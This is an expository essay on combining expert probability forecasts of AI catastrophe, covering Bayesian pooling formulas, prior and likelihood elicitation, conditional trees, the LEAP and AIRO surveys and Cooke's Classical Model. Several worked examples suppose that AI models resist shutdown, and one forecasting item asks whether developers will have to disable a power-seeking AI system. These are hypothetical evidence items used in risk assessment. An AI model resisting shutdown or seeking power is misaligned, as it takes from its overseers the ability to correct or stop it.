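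#### Taking out what experts have in common

The cleanest remedy is to ask what the experts would believe if they had seen only the shared evidence. Suppose the two experts who moved from 1% to 10% agree that the papers they have both read would alone justify 4%. That 4% can then replace 1% as the prior. Each expert's private evidence raised the odds from 1:24 to 1:9, which multiplied them by about 2.7. Applying that factor twice to odds of 1:24 gives a combined probability of 23%.

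Dietrich uses "prior" to mean the opinion a person holds after taking account of everything the whole group knows. A survey that asked experts for the likelihood ratio of a well-known body of published research would be collecting something else. Everyone on the panel would have seen that evidence, so their ratios would differ because they interpreted it differently. The organisers could reasonably average the ratios, but multiplying them would count the same papers once for every expert.

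Evidence is hardest to combine when it is shared by some members of the group but not all. In Dietrich's example, the first juror hears one witness, the second hears another, and the third hears both. Dietrich proves that, if separate items of evidence are independent of each other, the members' bodies of evidence are independent only if no item is partly shared in this way. The simplest solution is for the jurors to tell one another what the witnesses said, which makes the testimony part of everyone's prior.

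If they can't, each subgroup that shares information has to meet, work out what its members all know, and submit a joint opinion based on that alone. A longer version of the formula then divides out the overlaps. In the worst case every possible subgroup has to do this, and a panel of 20 has more than a million of them. Dietrich thinks the task is more manageable if the overlaps follow professional lines. A climate panel might need one opinion from each expert, one each from its physicists, biologists and meteorologists, and one from the whole panel. An AI panel could try something similar with the staff of each laboratory, if their employers allowed them to meet.

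### Counting the evidence instead of the opinions

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, propose an evidence-first method, in which a group combines its evidence before working out a probability. The members agree on a prior, list everything they have observed and strike out the duplicates. They then update that prior on the combined list.

In one of their examples, Ahmed and Beatrice are deciding whether Netflix should hire a developer of television series. Ahmed knows eight of the developer's shows, six of which succeeded, and Beatrice knows eight, two of which succeeded. Both began by treating every success rate as equally likely, so Ahmed gives the developer a 70% chance of success and Beatrice gives 30%. The average is 50%. When they compare lists, they find two failures on both. Together they know of 14 shows, eight successes and six failures, so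 the group's answer should be 56%. The average was too low because it counted the two shared failures twice.

The combined list also shows how strongly the group's probability should resist change, which Babic and colleagues call resilience. The probability alone doesn't show this. If Ahmed and Beatrice then watched three more of the developer's shows fail, their 56% would drop to 47%. With twice as much evidence behind it, the same 56% would drop only to 51%.

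When the members can't compare lists, the paper works out how far the group's answer could move. Suppose two people are estimating the share of white balls in an urn. Each has seen one white ball and nine blue ones, and each says 10%. If they saw the same white ball but different blue ones, together they have seen one white ball in 19, or 5.3%. If they saw the same blue balls but different white ones, they have seen two in 11, or 18.2%. As long as both have the same amount of evidence, the group's answer must lie between those limits.

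This range is narrow because it comes from treating the question as one about a frequency. When the question was whether a single hypothesis is true, two experts at 10% could justify a combined estimate anywhere from 1.2% to 55%. AI catastrophe provides no draws to count. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics relied on the slowness of most change, and the concerned group relied on the fate of less intelligent species. Both can be listed as evidence, but nobody knows how many draws the extinction of the large mammals should count as.

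The members also have to agree on a starting prior. Babic and colleagues point out that apparent differences in priors are often differences in earlier evidence. Two people who learned about urns at different circuses may approach a third circus with opposite expectations, and the group can count what they saw at the first two as evidence. A and B could try to trace their priors back to earlier evidence in the same way, but they might still disagree after listing all of it. Babic and colleagues think the method could work without a common starting prior, but somebody would then have to choose the group's prior, as with Dietrich's formula.

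### When luck decides part of the outcome

The urn also shows that experts can have separate evidence and still have no reason to move beyond their average. Suppose two people have each seen a different 1,000 draws, and 100 of each person's draws were white. Both give a 10% chance that the next ball will be white. Together they have seen 200 white balls in 2,000, so the answer is still 10%. Multiplying their odds would give about 1%. That fails because it requires the two sets of draws to be independent given the colour of the next ball. They are independent only given the contents of the urn, which the colour of one more ball would barely reveal.

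AI catastrophe may be more like the next ball than like a defendant's guilt. Suppose AI development is either safe, with no chance of catastrophe, or dangerous, with a 20% chance. Two experts initially think it is 5% likely to be dangerous, so their probability of catastrophe is 1%. Each then sees independent evidence that raises the probability of danger to 50%, and so the probability of catastrophe to 10%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 19, so together they make it 95% likely that development is dangerous, and the group should put catastrophe at 19%.

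These experts moved from 1% to 10% on independent evidence, just as the pair for whom the answer was 55% did. But the right conclusion is very different, because here further evidence could never push the probability of catastrophe above 20%. Organisers who wanted to multiply likelihood ratios would do better to ask about the hypothesis that the evidence bears on, such as whether advanced AI systems will develop goals their developers didn't intend. They could then ask separately how likely a catastrophe would be if that were true.

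### What a rule can guarantee without the priors

Most surveys have collected only headline probabilities. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, worked out how well anyone can combine two forecasts without knowing the experts' priors or what evidence they have. In their model, as in the example of safe and dangerous development, the experts have evidence about an unknown state of the world. That state sets the probability of the event, but whether the event happens can still depend on chance.

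Their rule multiplies the two experts' odds and raises the result to the power 0.585. A power of 0.5 would give the geometric pool, and a power of 1 would be plain multiplication, which counts the prior twice. In their example, two experts start at 80%, or odds of 4, and independent evidence moves each to odds of 8. The right combined odds are 16, a probability of 94%, but plain multiplication gives 64, or 98.5%. The power of 0.585 limits this error and allows for some overlap in the evidence. For two experts who both say 10%, the rule gives 7%.

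Chen and colleagues judge a rule by its regret, the average squared gap between its forecast and that of an ideal forecaster who knows the priors and has all the evidence. If the experts' evidence is independent given the state of the world, the regret of Chen and colleagues' rule is at most 0.0255, while the simple average's can reach 0.0625. No rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. When the state fully determines the outcome, the best power falls to 0.517, which makes the rule nearly the same as the geometric pool.

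These results are impressive for a rule that uses so little information, and they give some support to the geometric pool as a default. They are much less useful for rare disasters. A regret of 0.0255 corresponds to a typical gap of 16 percentage points. If the true prior for catastrophe were 2%, always forecasting zero, regardless of the experts' judgments, would have a regret of at most 0.02, which is better than the guaranteed 0.0255.

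The guarantee also disappears if there are no limits on how the experts' evidence can be related. Suppose an event will happen only if two tossed coins match, and each expert sees one coin. Each will say 50% whatever they see, although together they would know the answer. No formula can recover the answer from two reports of 50%. Chen and colleagues confirm that, without such limits, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%.

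Over many similar questions, the forecasts of an expert who updates correctly will average to the expert's prior. When the evidence is independent and there is no random noise, that average is enough to recover the ideal forecast exactly. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so organisers who want to know the experts' priors will have to ask for them.

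## Can experts report a prior and a likelihood ratio for AI catastrophe?

*Probability and evidence* (Mortera and Dawid, 2008) explains that the prior odds of guilt can reasonably differ from one juror to the next. Forensic scientists are therefore often instructed to give courts only a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to others. A scientist who finds a DNA match can look up how common the profile is, but an AI expert has nothing similar to look up. A survey meant to explain why AI experts disagree would also need their priors.

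### A prior needs a starting point

An expert's prior for AI catastrophe is undefined until the organisers say which evidence to leave out. They can't ask experts to leave out everything they know about AI, because someone who knew nothing about it wouldn't understand the question. Experts also can't report what they believed before they learned about AI, because many have worked in the field for decades and most probably never put a number on the risk when they started.

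Memory errors would also distort the results, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it (hindsight bias). The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which people couldn't compensate for this bias even when researchers warned them about it and encouraged them to try. Suppose an expert put the probability of catastrophe at 1% in 2019 and puts it at 10% now. The evidence since then has had a likelihood ratio of 11, but if the expert misremembers the 2019 figure as 4%, the ratio appears to be only 2.7.

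Organisers could instead give experts a reference class, meaning a set of past cases to start from. But much of the disagreement between the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration was about which class to use, so organisers who chose one would largely be settling the dispute in one side's favour.

Fixing a date is more neutral. The organisers could ask, "Knowing only what was public on 1 January 2020, what probability would you have given?" Experts would still have to imagine not knowing things they know, but they would all leave out the same evidence.

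A panel that meets repeatedly can avoid the problem by using its own records. If an expert said 2% in June 2026, that answer is a written prior for everything published afterwards. But the records can explain only later changes. Two experts who were already far apart in June would remain so, and the records wouldn't show why they disagreed.

Early builders of medical software faced a similar problem. MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infections, stored a number for how strongly each piece of evidence supported each diagnosis. Its builders collected these numbers by asking doctors vague questions, such as how strongly the evidence confirmed the hypothesis. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) suggests two more precise methods. One is to ask experts how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.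 The other is to ask what probability they would give the hypothesis after seeing the evidence, if their prior were one half. With that prior, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so an answer of 80% means a ratio of 4.

Experts don't have to recall anything to use an imagined prior, but they may find it hard to take seriously. An expert who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand has to pretend it is 50%. The same paper notes that people tend to anchor on priors, and this expert might well answer 55% rather than 80% because 80% sounds absurd.

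### Catastrophe can happen by several routes

Even with an agreed baseline, an expert may have no single likelihood ratio to report. AI could cause a catastrophe because people lose control of it or because they misuse it, for example to design a weapon, and evidence about one route may be irrelevant to the other.

Suppose a laboratory finds that its AI models resist shutdown. Two experts, Ines and Omar, agree on how probable this finding was. They give it a probability of 0.8 if the world is heading for a loss of control, 0.2 if it is heading for catastrophic misuse, and 0.2 if no catastrophe is coming. They differ only in how they divide the risk. Ines puts 90% of it on loss of control and 10% on misuse, while Omar does the reverse. Their likelihood ratios for catastrophe as a whole are:

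Ines: (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.2 = 3.7

Omar: (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.2 = 1.3

If both start at 5%, Ines moves to 16% and Omar to about 6%. They agree about every detail of the finding, but a survey that asked them for a prior and a likelihood ratio would record the same prior and different ratios. Its readers would wrongly conclude that Ines and Omar interpret the finding differently. They actually disagree about the prior probabilities of more specific possibilities, which a single number for catastrophe doesn't show.

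Sevilla explains in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* that when a question has three possible outcomes, there is no objective way to summarise an update as if it had only two. Merging two outcomes means adding their probabilities but averaging their likelihoods, weighted by the person's own priors. Researchers often publish likelihood ratios so that readers with different priors can use them, but a ratio for a merged outcome can't serve that purpose because it already depends on somebody's priors.

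Commenters on the post questioned whether this is a paradox. One thought it was better described as a common error in applying Bayes' rule. Another gave a simple example in which a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed lands heads. If you gave "fair" a probability of one half and thought the coin was otherwise two-headed, the result is evidence against a fair coin. If you gave "fair" the same probability but thought the coin was otherwise two-tailed, the result proves that it is fair.

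"No catastrophe" also combines different possibilities, such as AI progress stalling, or people building very powerful AI and controlling it well. Suppose two experts agree that AI is 80% likely to take over most AI research if the world is heading for catastrophe, 80% likely if people will control very powerful AI well, and 10% likely if progress will stall. If AI does take over most AI research, the likelihood ratio for catastrophe is 4.7 for an expert who thinks 90% of the worlds without catastrophe are ones where progress stalls, but only 1.1 for an expert who thinks 10% are.

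The ratio can also change from one finding to the next. After the first shutdown finding, Omar puts 31% of the remaining risk on loss of control, up from 10%. A second, independent finding of the same kind would therefore have a ratio of 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the first. The combined ratio would be 2.5, whereas multiplying 1.3 by itself gives only 1.7.

Organisers can address this by asking about each route separately, but they then also need to know how each expert divides the risk among the routes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a similar question, which was what the main cause of an existential catastrophe would be. At default settings, 88% of their answers were loss of control, 10% were competitive pressure between developers, and hardly any were malicious use. But a model that put 60% of the risk on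 loss of control would name it as the main cause every time, so these figures don't show how the models divide the risk. A survey should ask what percentage of the risk each expert assigns to each route.

### How well do people handle likelihoods?

Psychologists and intelligence agencies have studied whether people can report priors and likelihood ratios since at least the 1960s. An experiment described in the CIA article *Theorem for Prediction* gave people a series of events that might or might not be leading to war. For each event, they estimated how much more likely it would be under each of five war hypotheses than under peace. They also estimated the overall odds themselves. When their likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a war hypothesis, their own estimate was typically about 2 to 1.

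Psychologists use the term conservatism for people's tendency to change their minds less than their own reading of the evidence implies. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) describes a remedy in which people estimate the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and a computer combines the ratios by Bayes' rule. This is very close to the proposal for AI surveys, and it assumes that people are better at judging individual pieces of evidence than at combining them.

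The war experiment shows that the two ways of asking can give very different results, but it doesn't prove that 19 to 1 was the better answer. If some of the events had a common cause, multiplying their ratios would have been double counting, and people who settled on a lower total might have been right.

Conservative updating makes it unreliable to infer an expert's prior from their headline probability and likelihood ratio. Suppose an expert started at even odds, judged that the evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of 19, and then reported a headline probability of 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. Dividing 2 by 19 gives prior odds of about 1:9.5, so the organisers would infer a prior of about 10% for someone who started at 50%, entirely because the expert updated too little on the evidence. Organisers therefore need to ask for the prior directly, even though they could calculate it in theory.

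People can also make the opposite mistake, base-rate neglect, which means judging by the evidence and ignoring the prior. Someone who started at 0.1% and saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should end at 0.4%, but a person who ignored the prior would say 80%. Dhami (2019) warns that analysis of competing hypotheses, a popular technique among intelligence analysts, may encourage this error. Analysts using it count the pieces of evidence that conflict with each hypothesis, but get no guidance on how to use their earlier beliefs. The technique is most likely to depart from Bayes' rule when the prior is far from even, as it is for most experts on AI catastrophe.

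Training seems to help. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts comparable sets of problems before and immediately after a short lesson on how to organise the information. After the lesson, their answers agreed better with one another and with Bayes' rule. It is unclear how long the improvement would last. The problems also supplied the information the analysts needed, whereas an AI expert has to come up with the likelihoods.

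Likelihood ratios are difficult for experts to come up with because they require a detailed understanding of each hypothesis. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that you have to understand each one well enough to imagine living in a world where it is true. A sceptic who finds the idea of AI catastrophe incoherent cannot picture the years leading up to one, and so can only guess how likely a certain laboratory result would be in that world. A very worried expert may find it just as hard to picture how things could go well.

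Experts in a less speculative field have managed a similar task. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag et al., 2013) describes building a model to help doctors choose treatments for oesophageal cancer, part of which needed about a thousand conditional probabilities. Standard methods failed with the project's two cancer specialists, who struggled with mathematical notation and couldn't picture a hundred patients with the same rare combination of features. When asked to mark several answers on one line, they tended to space the marks attractively.

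The researchers then wrote each question as a short description of a patient, next to a scale marked with words and numbers. The specialists answered 150 to 200 questions an hour and said they were comfortable with the method. But they had treated many patients with the disease, and the descriptions often reminded them of particular people. No AI expert can draw on memories of previous AI catastrophes. The researchers also treated the answers as rough first estimates and planned to refine the ones that mattered most.

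Some experts may refuse to give exact numbers. Druzdzel (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, proposes accepting whatever they are willing to say, including inequalities and purely qualitative statements, and treating each answer as a limit on the possible probabilities. For example, an expert might say that a finding is between two and ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. An expert with a prior of 1% would then end up between 2% and 9%. That range is wide, but it probably reflects what the expert knows better than an exact ratio such as 4.3 would.

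### Working backwards from the answer

An expert can also choose a prior to fit a conclusion they already hold. Suppose an expert has said publicly that the risk is 20% and judges the evidence to have a likelihood ratio of 4. Only a prior of 5.9% is consistent with both numbers, so the expert reports 5.9%. Checking the arithmetic can't reveal that the expert worked backward to the prior, because the three numbers satisfy Bayes' rule.

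An expert who has only ever had a general sense that the risk is about 20% may sincerely try to split that figure into a prior and a likelihood ratio, and a natural way to do so is to adjust the two until they produce 20%. The survey would then contain no more information than the headline probability, though it would appear to contain much more.

Strategic misreporting could do more damage. An expert who wanted 20% to look like the result of overwhelming evidence could claim a prior of 0.1% and a likelihood ratio of 250, and so appear to be a sceptic persuaded by the facts. If the organisers then used Dietrich's formula, which accepts each expert's own report of how strong their evidence is, that one claim could outweigh the rest of the panel.

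Organisers can make it harder for experts to work backwards from a headline probability to a prior and likelihood ratio by having half the panel give the headline probability first and the other half give it last. If the prior and likelihood ratio combine to give the headline figure almost exactly in the first group but miss it by a wide margin in the second, the first group was probably working backwards. Asking about several pieces of evidence on different days also helps, since few people will bother to keep all the numbers consistent with a conclusion they want.

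The most reliable way to keep experts from adjusting their answers to suit a finding is to ask them beforehand how much it would change their minds.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens. Experts find it more familiar than a likelihood ratio, and they can base it on their current beliefs without recalling earlier ones. If they also give an unconditional forecast, organisers can calculate the likelihood ratio of the assumed event.

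LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts, has collected forecasts of both kinds. In its ninth wave, experts estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe in two scenarios for 2030. AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow-progress scenario, but can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid-progress one. The table gives the median expert's answers and the likelihood ratios they imply.

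| Catastrophe by | Overall | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio for slow progress | Ratio for rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.27 | 3.4 |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0.49 | 2.6 |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 0.39 | 2.1 |

The overall odds of a catastrophe by 2100 are 1:19. Rapid progress by 2030 would raise them to 1:9, a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1. Slow progress would lower them to 1:49, a factor of 19/49, or about 0.4. Rapid progress would therefore be modest evidence of a catastrophe this century, about half as strong as the finding with a ratio of 4 that A and B read.

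However, these ratios come from medians, which need not obey Bayes' rule even if every expert's answers do. The following example uses three experts whose answers are all coherent.

| Expert | Overall | With rapid progress | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 10% | 11 |
| Second | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Third | 20% | 21% | 1.1 |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 1.2 |

The median forecasts are 5% and 10%, as in LEAP, and the ratio calculated from them is 2.1. But none of the three has a ratio near 2.1, and the median ratio is only 1.2. The correct method is to calculate a ratio for each respondent and then summarise the ratios. The institute did something similar for another question in the same survey, calculating the share of all catastrophic risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. The institute could calculate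 individual likelihood ratios from the answers it already has.

A fuller check would also need the probability of each scenario, because an expert's overall forecast should equal the average of their forecasts for the scenarios, weighted by those probabilities. In an earlier LEAP report, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The report originally described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the wording. Because the figure is a forecast of other people's opinions, it can't be used in Bayes' rule as a probability of rapid progress.

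If A and B gave rapid progress the same likelihood ratio, their conditional forecasts would show that they agree on how strong that evidence is. But the forecasts wouldn't explain why A started at 0.1% and B at 20%. Each expert's overall forecast already includes everything they have learned so far, so a conditional forecast measures only the weight of future evidence.

Experts have also made conditional forecasts about narrower risks. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several stated abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. If those two medians came from one person, the ratio would be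 about 5. A virologist can picture how such a model would help someone make a pathogen, so this may be an easier question than one about AI in general.

#### Asking language models instead

AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of language models, also makes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI system will have on a general capability index in six months. It then forecasts the risks assuming the score is higher or lower than expected. In September 2026, the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. The institute reports that when each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the panel's overall forecast of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

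When probabilities are this small, multiplying the probability by 1.42 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.42. This is lower than LEAP's 3.4 for rapid progress by 2030, but the two are compatible because AIRO's models assumed a moderately good six months, whereas LEAP's experts assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans. AIRO's figure also combines forecasts that assume different scores, because each model has its own 75th percentile. It would be easier to interpret if all the models assumed the same score.

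Language models can make many forecasts without tiring, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) notes. An organiser can also ask a model for its prior in one session and its likelihood ratios in another. Without any memory of the first session, the model couldn't adjust its ratios to fit the prior it gave. That would rule out the most obvious form of working backwards, which can't be ruled out with a human expert. The answers would describe the models' judgments rather than the experts', but they would be an easy way to find out which questions are confusing.

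### Conditional trees

Conditional forecasts are useful only if the assumed events matter. The institute spent more than a year looking for such events, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with a forecast and branches according to whether certain earlier events happen, with a new forecast at the end of each branch.

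The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions. The interviewees learned the basics of the method in about ten minutes, and many experts said it made them think in new ways.

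Eight sceptical superforecasters judged all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these judgments and some other ratings to choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on it. Eleven concerned experts each answered a random selection of three or six questions. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

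The researchers scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer was expected to remove. A score of 100% would mean that the answer removed all of that uncertainty. The table gives the results for some of the best questions, along with the average factor by which each event would multiply the probability of extinction.

| Event | Superforecasters: factor | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: factor | Experts: uncertainty removed |
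|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| By 2030, specialists agree that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be cheap enough to make | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | 23 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
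| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no highly capable AI system passes tests of alignment | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, superforecasters scored those from the interviews nine times as high on average as popular questions from forecasting websites. But even the best interview questions would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The samples were also tiny, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

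Two rows of the table look like the problem of Ines and Omar in real data. News that deadly pathogens were cheap to make would raise the superforecasters' average forecast and lower the experts', as we would expect if the superforecasters put more of the risk on misuse. The absence of aligned AI by 2070 would worry the experts but reassure the superforecasters. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that no highly capable AI of any kind would exist. Both groups could agree about how dangerous a misaligned system would be and still change their forecasts in opposite directions. But only four to eight people answered each question, so chance could also explain these differences.

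Some of the opinions behind the averages are extreme. Most of the score for the first event in the table came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Bayes' rule can turn these answers into likelihoods. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives a 0.05% chance that both the event and extinction happen, which is half of this person's total extinction risk. The forecaster therefore gives the event a 50% chance if extinction will happen and about 0.45% if it won't, for a likelihood ratio of about 111. Few people would report that ratio if a survey asked for it directly.

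#### Were the answers stable?

Participants often struggled to give coherent forecasts at first. If someone thinks an event is 20% likely and that extinction would be 10% likely if the event happened, their overall probability of extinction must be at least 2%, but participants sometimes gave a lower one. The survey software flagged these errors and prompted people to revise their answers, and the researchers followed up with anyone whose answers remained inconsistent. This removes contradictions but doesn't show which of the numbers was wrong.

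The answers were also not always repeatable. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the careful ones they gave two months later. The superforecaster with the likelihood ratio of 111 had given the identically worded question a much lower score in the quick round. Scores for the questions about later years were far more consistent, with a correlation of 0.99, although one person's extreme answer largely determined the top score both times. The one-minute limit on quick judgments surely caused some of the instability, so these results are stronger evidence against rushing people than against the method.

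Thinking in branches may also change the forecast. In a follow-up survey, seven of the superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of four events and saw what overall risk their answers implied. Two had raised their estimates of extinction since the earlier survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. The two may have reacted to news in the months between the surveys, or the exercise may have made them notice risks they had overlooked. If the exercise was responsible, a survey that asks for parts will get a different overall probability from one that doesn't, and organisers shouldn't attribute the whole difference to a change in opinion.

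The institute has since posted the ultimate question and four of the best indicators on Metaculus, a public forecasting website (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). McCaslin and colleagues also suggest asking participants again from 2030, as the answers become known, to see whether they update by as much as they said they would, which would directly test their stated likelihood ratios.

### What a questionnaire could look like

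The following questionnaire combines these lessons for a panel like LEAP. It uses LEAP's definition of catastrophe and a deadline of 2100. The baseline date is 10 June 2026, when the ninth wave closed, so returning experts have already recorded an overall prior.

1. **Baseline.** Knowing only what was public on 10 June 2026, divide 100% between four outcomes: a catastrophe through loss of control, a catastrophe through misuse, a catastrophe by some other route, and no catastrophe.
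2. **First piece of evidence.** On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's AI models. How likely was an order of this kind, by the end of that month, under each of the four outcomes?
3. **Second piece of evidence.** In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Given the US order, how likely was this by the end of July under each of the four outcomes?
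4. **Future evidence.** How likely is it, under each of the four outcomes, that developers will have to disable an expensive AI system before 2030 because it seeks power?
5. **Headline probability.** Taking everything you know into account, how likely is a catastrophe by 2100?

The third step mentions the US order because the two events may be related. Asking about the second event given the first avoids counting any overlap twice. Hindsight can't bias answers to the fourth step, and organisers can check later whether the experts updated as their answers implied. Since the whole panel knows about the named events, organisers should average the ratios across experts rather than multiply them.

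Each question should briefly describe a situation in words, like those for the cancer specialists. One might be: "Imagine a world in which people lose control of AI before 2100 and more than a tenth of humanity dies. It is 10 June 2026. How likely is it that the US government will cut off foreign access to a leading AI model this month?" Words on the answer scale should be chosen carefully. Van der Gaag and colleagues placed "improbable" at about 15%, but their specialists took it to mean 5% or less.

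Experts should also be able to correct the list of routes. They may not think in the categories they are given, but *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* observes that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one. Those who put a lot of the risk on "some other route" should be able to name it.

The software would then do the arithmetic. The next table shows the calculation for an expert with a 5% prior, using the earlier finding that AI models resist shutdown.

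| Outcome | Baseline | Probability of the finding | Baseline × probability | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3% | 0.8 | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| Misuse | 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Other route | 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| No catastrophe | 95% | 0.2 | 19.0% | 87.2% |

Dividing each entry in the fourth column by the column's total, 21.8%, gives the updated probabilities. The probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to 12.8%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.8. If the expert's headline probability is 7%, the software would show both figures and prompt the expert to explain the difference. The expert might have been too conservative, might have exaggerated the finding, or might know something reassuring that was not in the survey. Organisers should let the expert revise any answer but keep the originals, because the size of the first mismatch helps indicate how far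 to trust the expert's other answers.

This makes 17 answers, which would take five to seven minutes at the cancer specialists' pace. That is far too fast for a subject where experts have no past cases to recall. McCaslin and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per question, so three pieces of evidence would take an hour. Ten minutes of instruction, 15 for the baseline, five for the headline probability and 15 to resolve inconsistencies would bring the total to an hour and three-quarters. The organisers would also need time to prepare. Van der Gaag and colleagues spent about ten hours preparing the text for each two-hour interview.

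Experts may not agree to complete the full questionnaire. Experts in the conditional-trees study were happy to suggest questions but much less enthusiastic about answering them. If each expert considered one piece of evidence instead of three, the questionnaire would take a little over an hour. The panel could still cover all the evidence, but the organisers could no longer check any one expert's headline probability against all of it.

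## Can experts be weighted by how well they forecast other things?

Survey organisers must decide how much weight to give each expert's answer. In a linear pool, the pooled probability of catastrophe is 0.5% if A gets 98% of the weight and B gets 2%, but 19.6% if those weights are swapped.

LEAP and the 2022 tournament reported medians, which treat every expert alike. An alternative is to test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model for this purpose in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it to estimate risks from nuclear accidents, food-borne diseases, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

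### How the Classical Model sets the weights

Each expert answers the questions the organisers care about, along with perhaps 10 to 15 calibration questions from the expert's own field. The organisers know the answers to the calibration questions or will soon know them. For example, 48 experts on food-borne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (200 did).

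For each question, experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 50, 180 and 600 to the beef question thinks there is a 5% chance the true number is below 50, a 50% chance it is below 180, and a 95% chance it is below 600.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in the lowest band 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bands 45% of the time, and in the highest band 5% of the time. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures how far an expert's results depart from those shares:

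statistic = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

N is the number of questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each band, and ln is the natural logarithm. A band with no true answers adds zero.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will miss the ideal shares a little by chance. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a statistic at least this large. Cooke computes it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation with ten questions.

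An overconfident expert might give ranges so narrow that, out of ten true answers, three fall below the range, two in each middle band and three above it. The statistic is then 20 × (0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.444), or 15.0, and the calibration score is 0.002. The table compares this expert with three others.

| Below the range | Lower middle | Upper middle | Above the range | Statistic | Calibration score |
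|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because the ideal counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, and the actual counts must be whole numbers. The expert in the second row scores a little lower because every answer fell within their ranges, and one in ten should have fallen outside.

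A second score rewards experts for being informative. The analyst takes a scale wide enough to hold every expert's answers and measures how much more concentrated an expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that scale:

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Each r is the fraction of the scale that its band covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76. The analyst averages these scores over all the questions for each expert.

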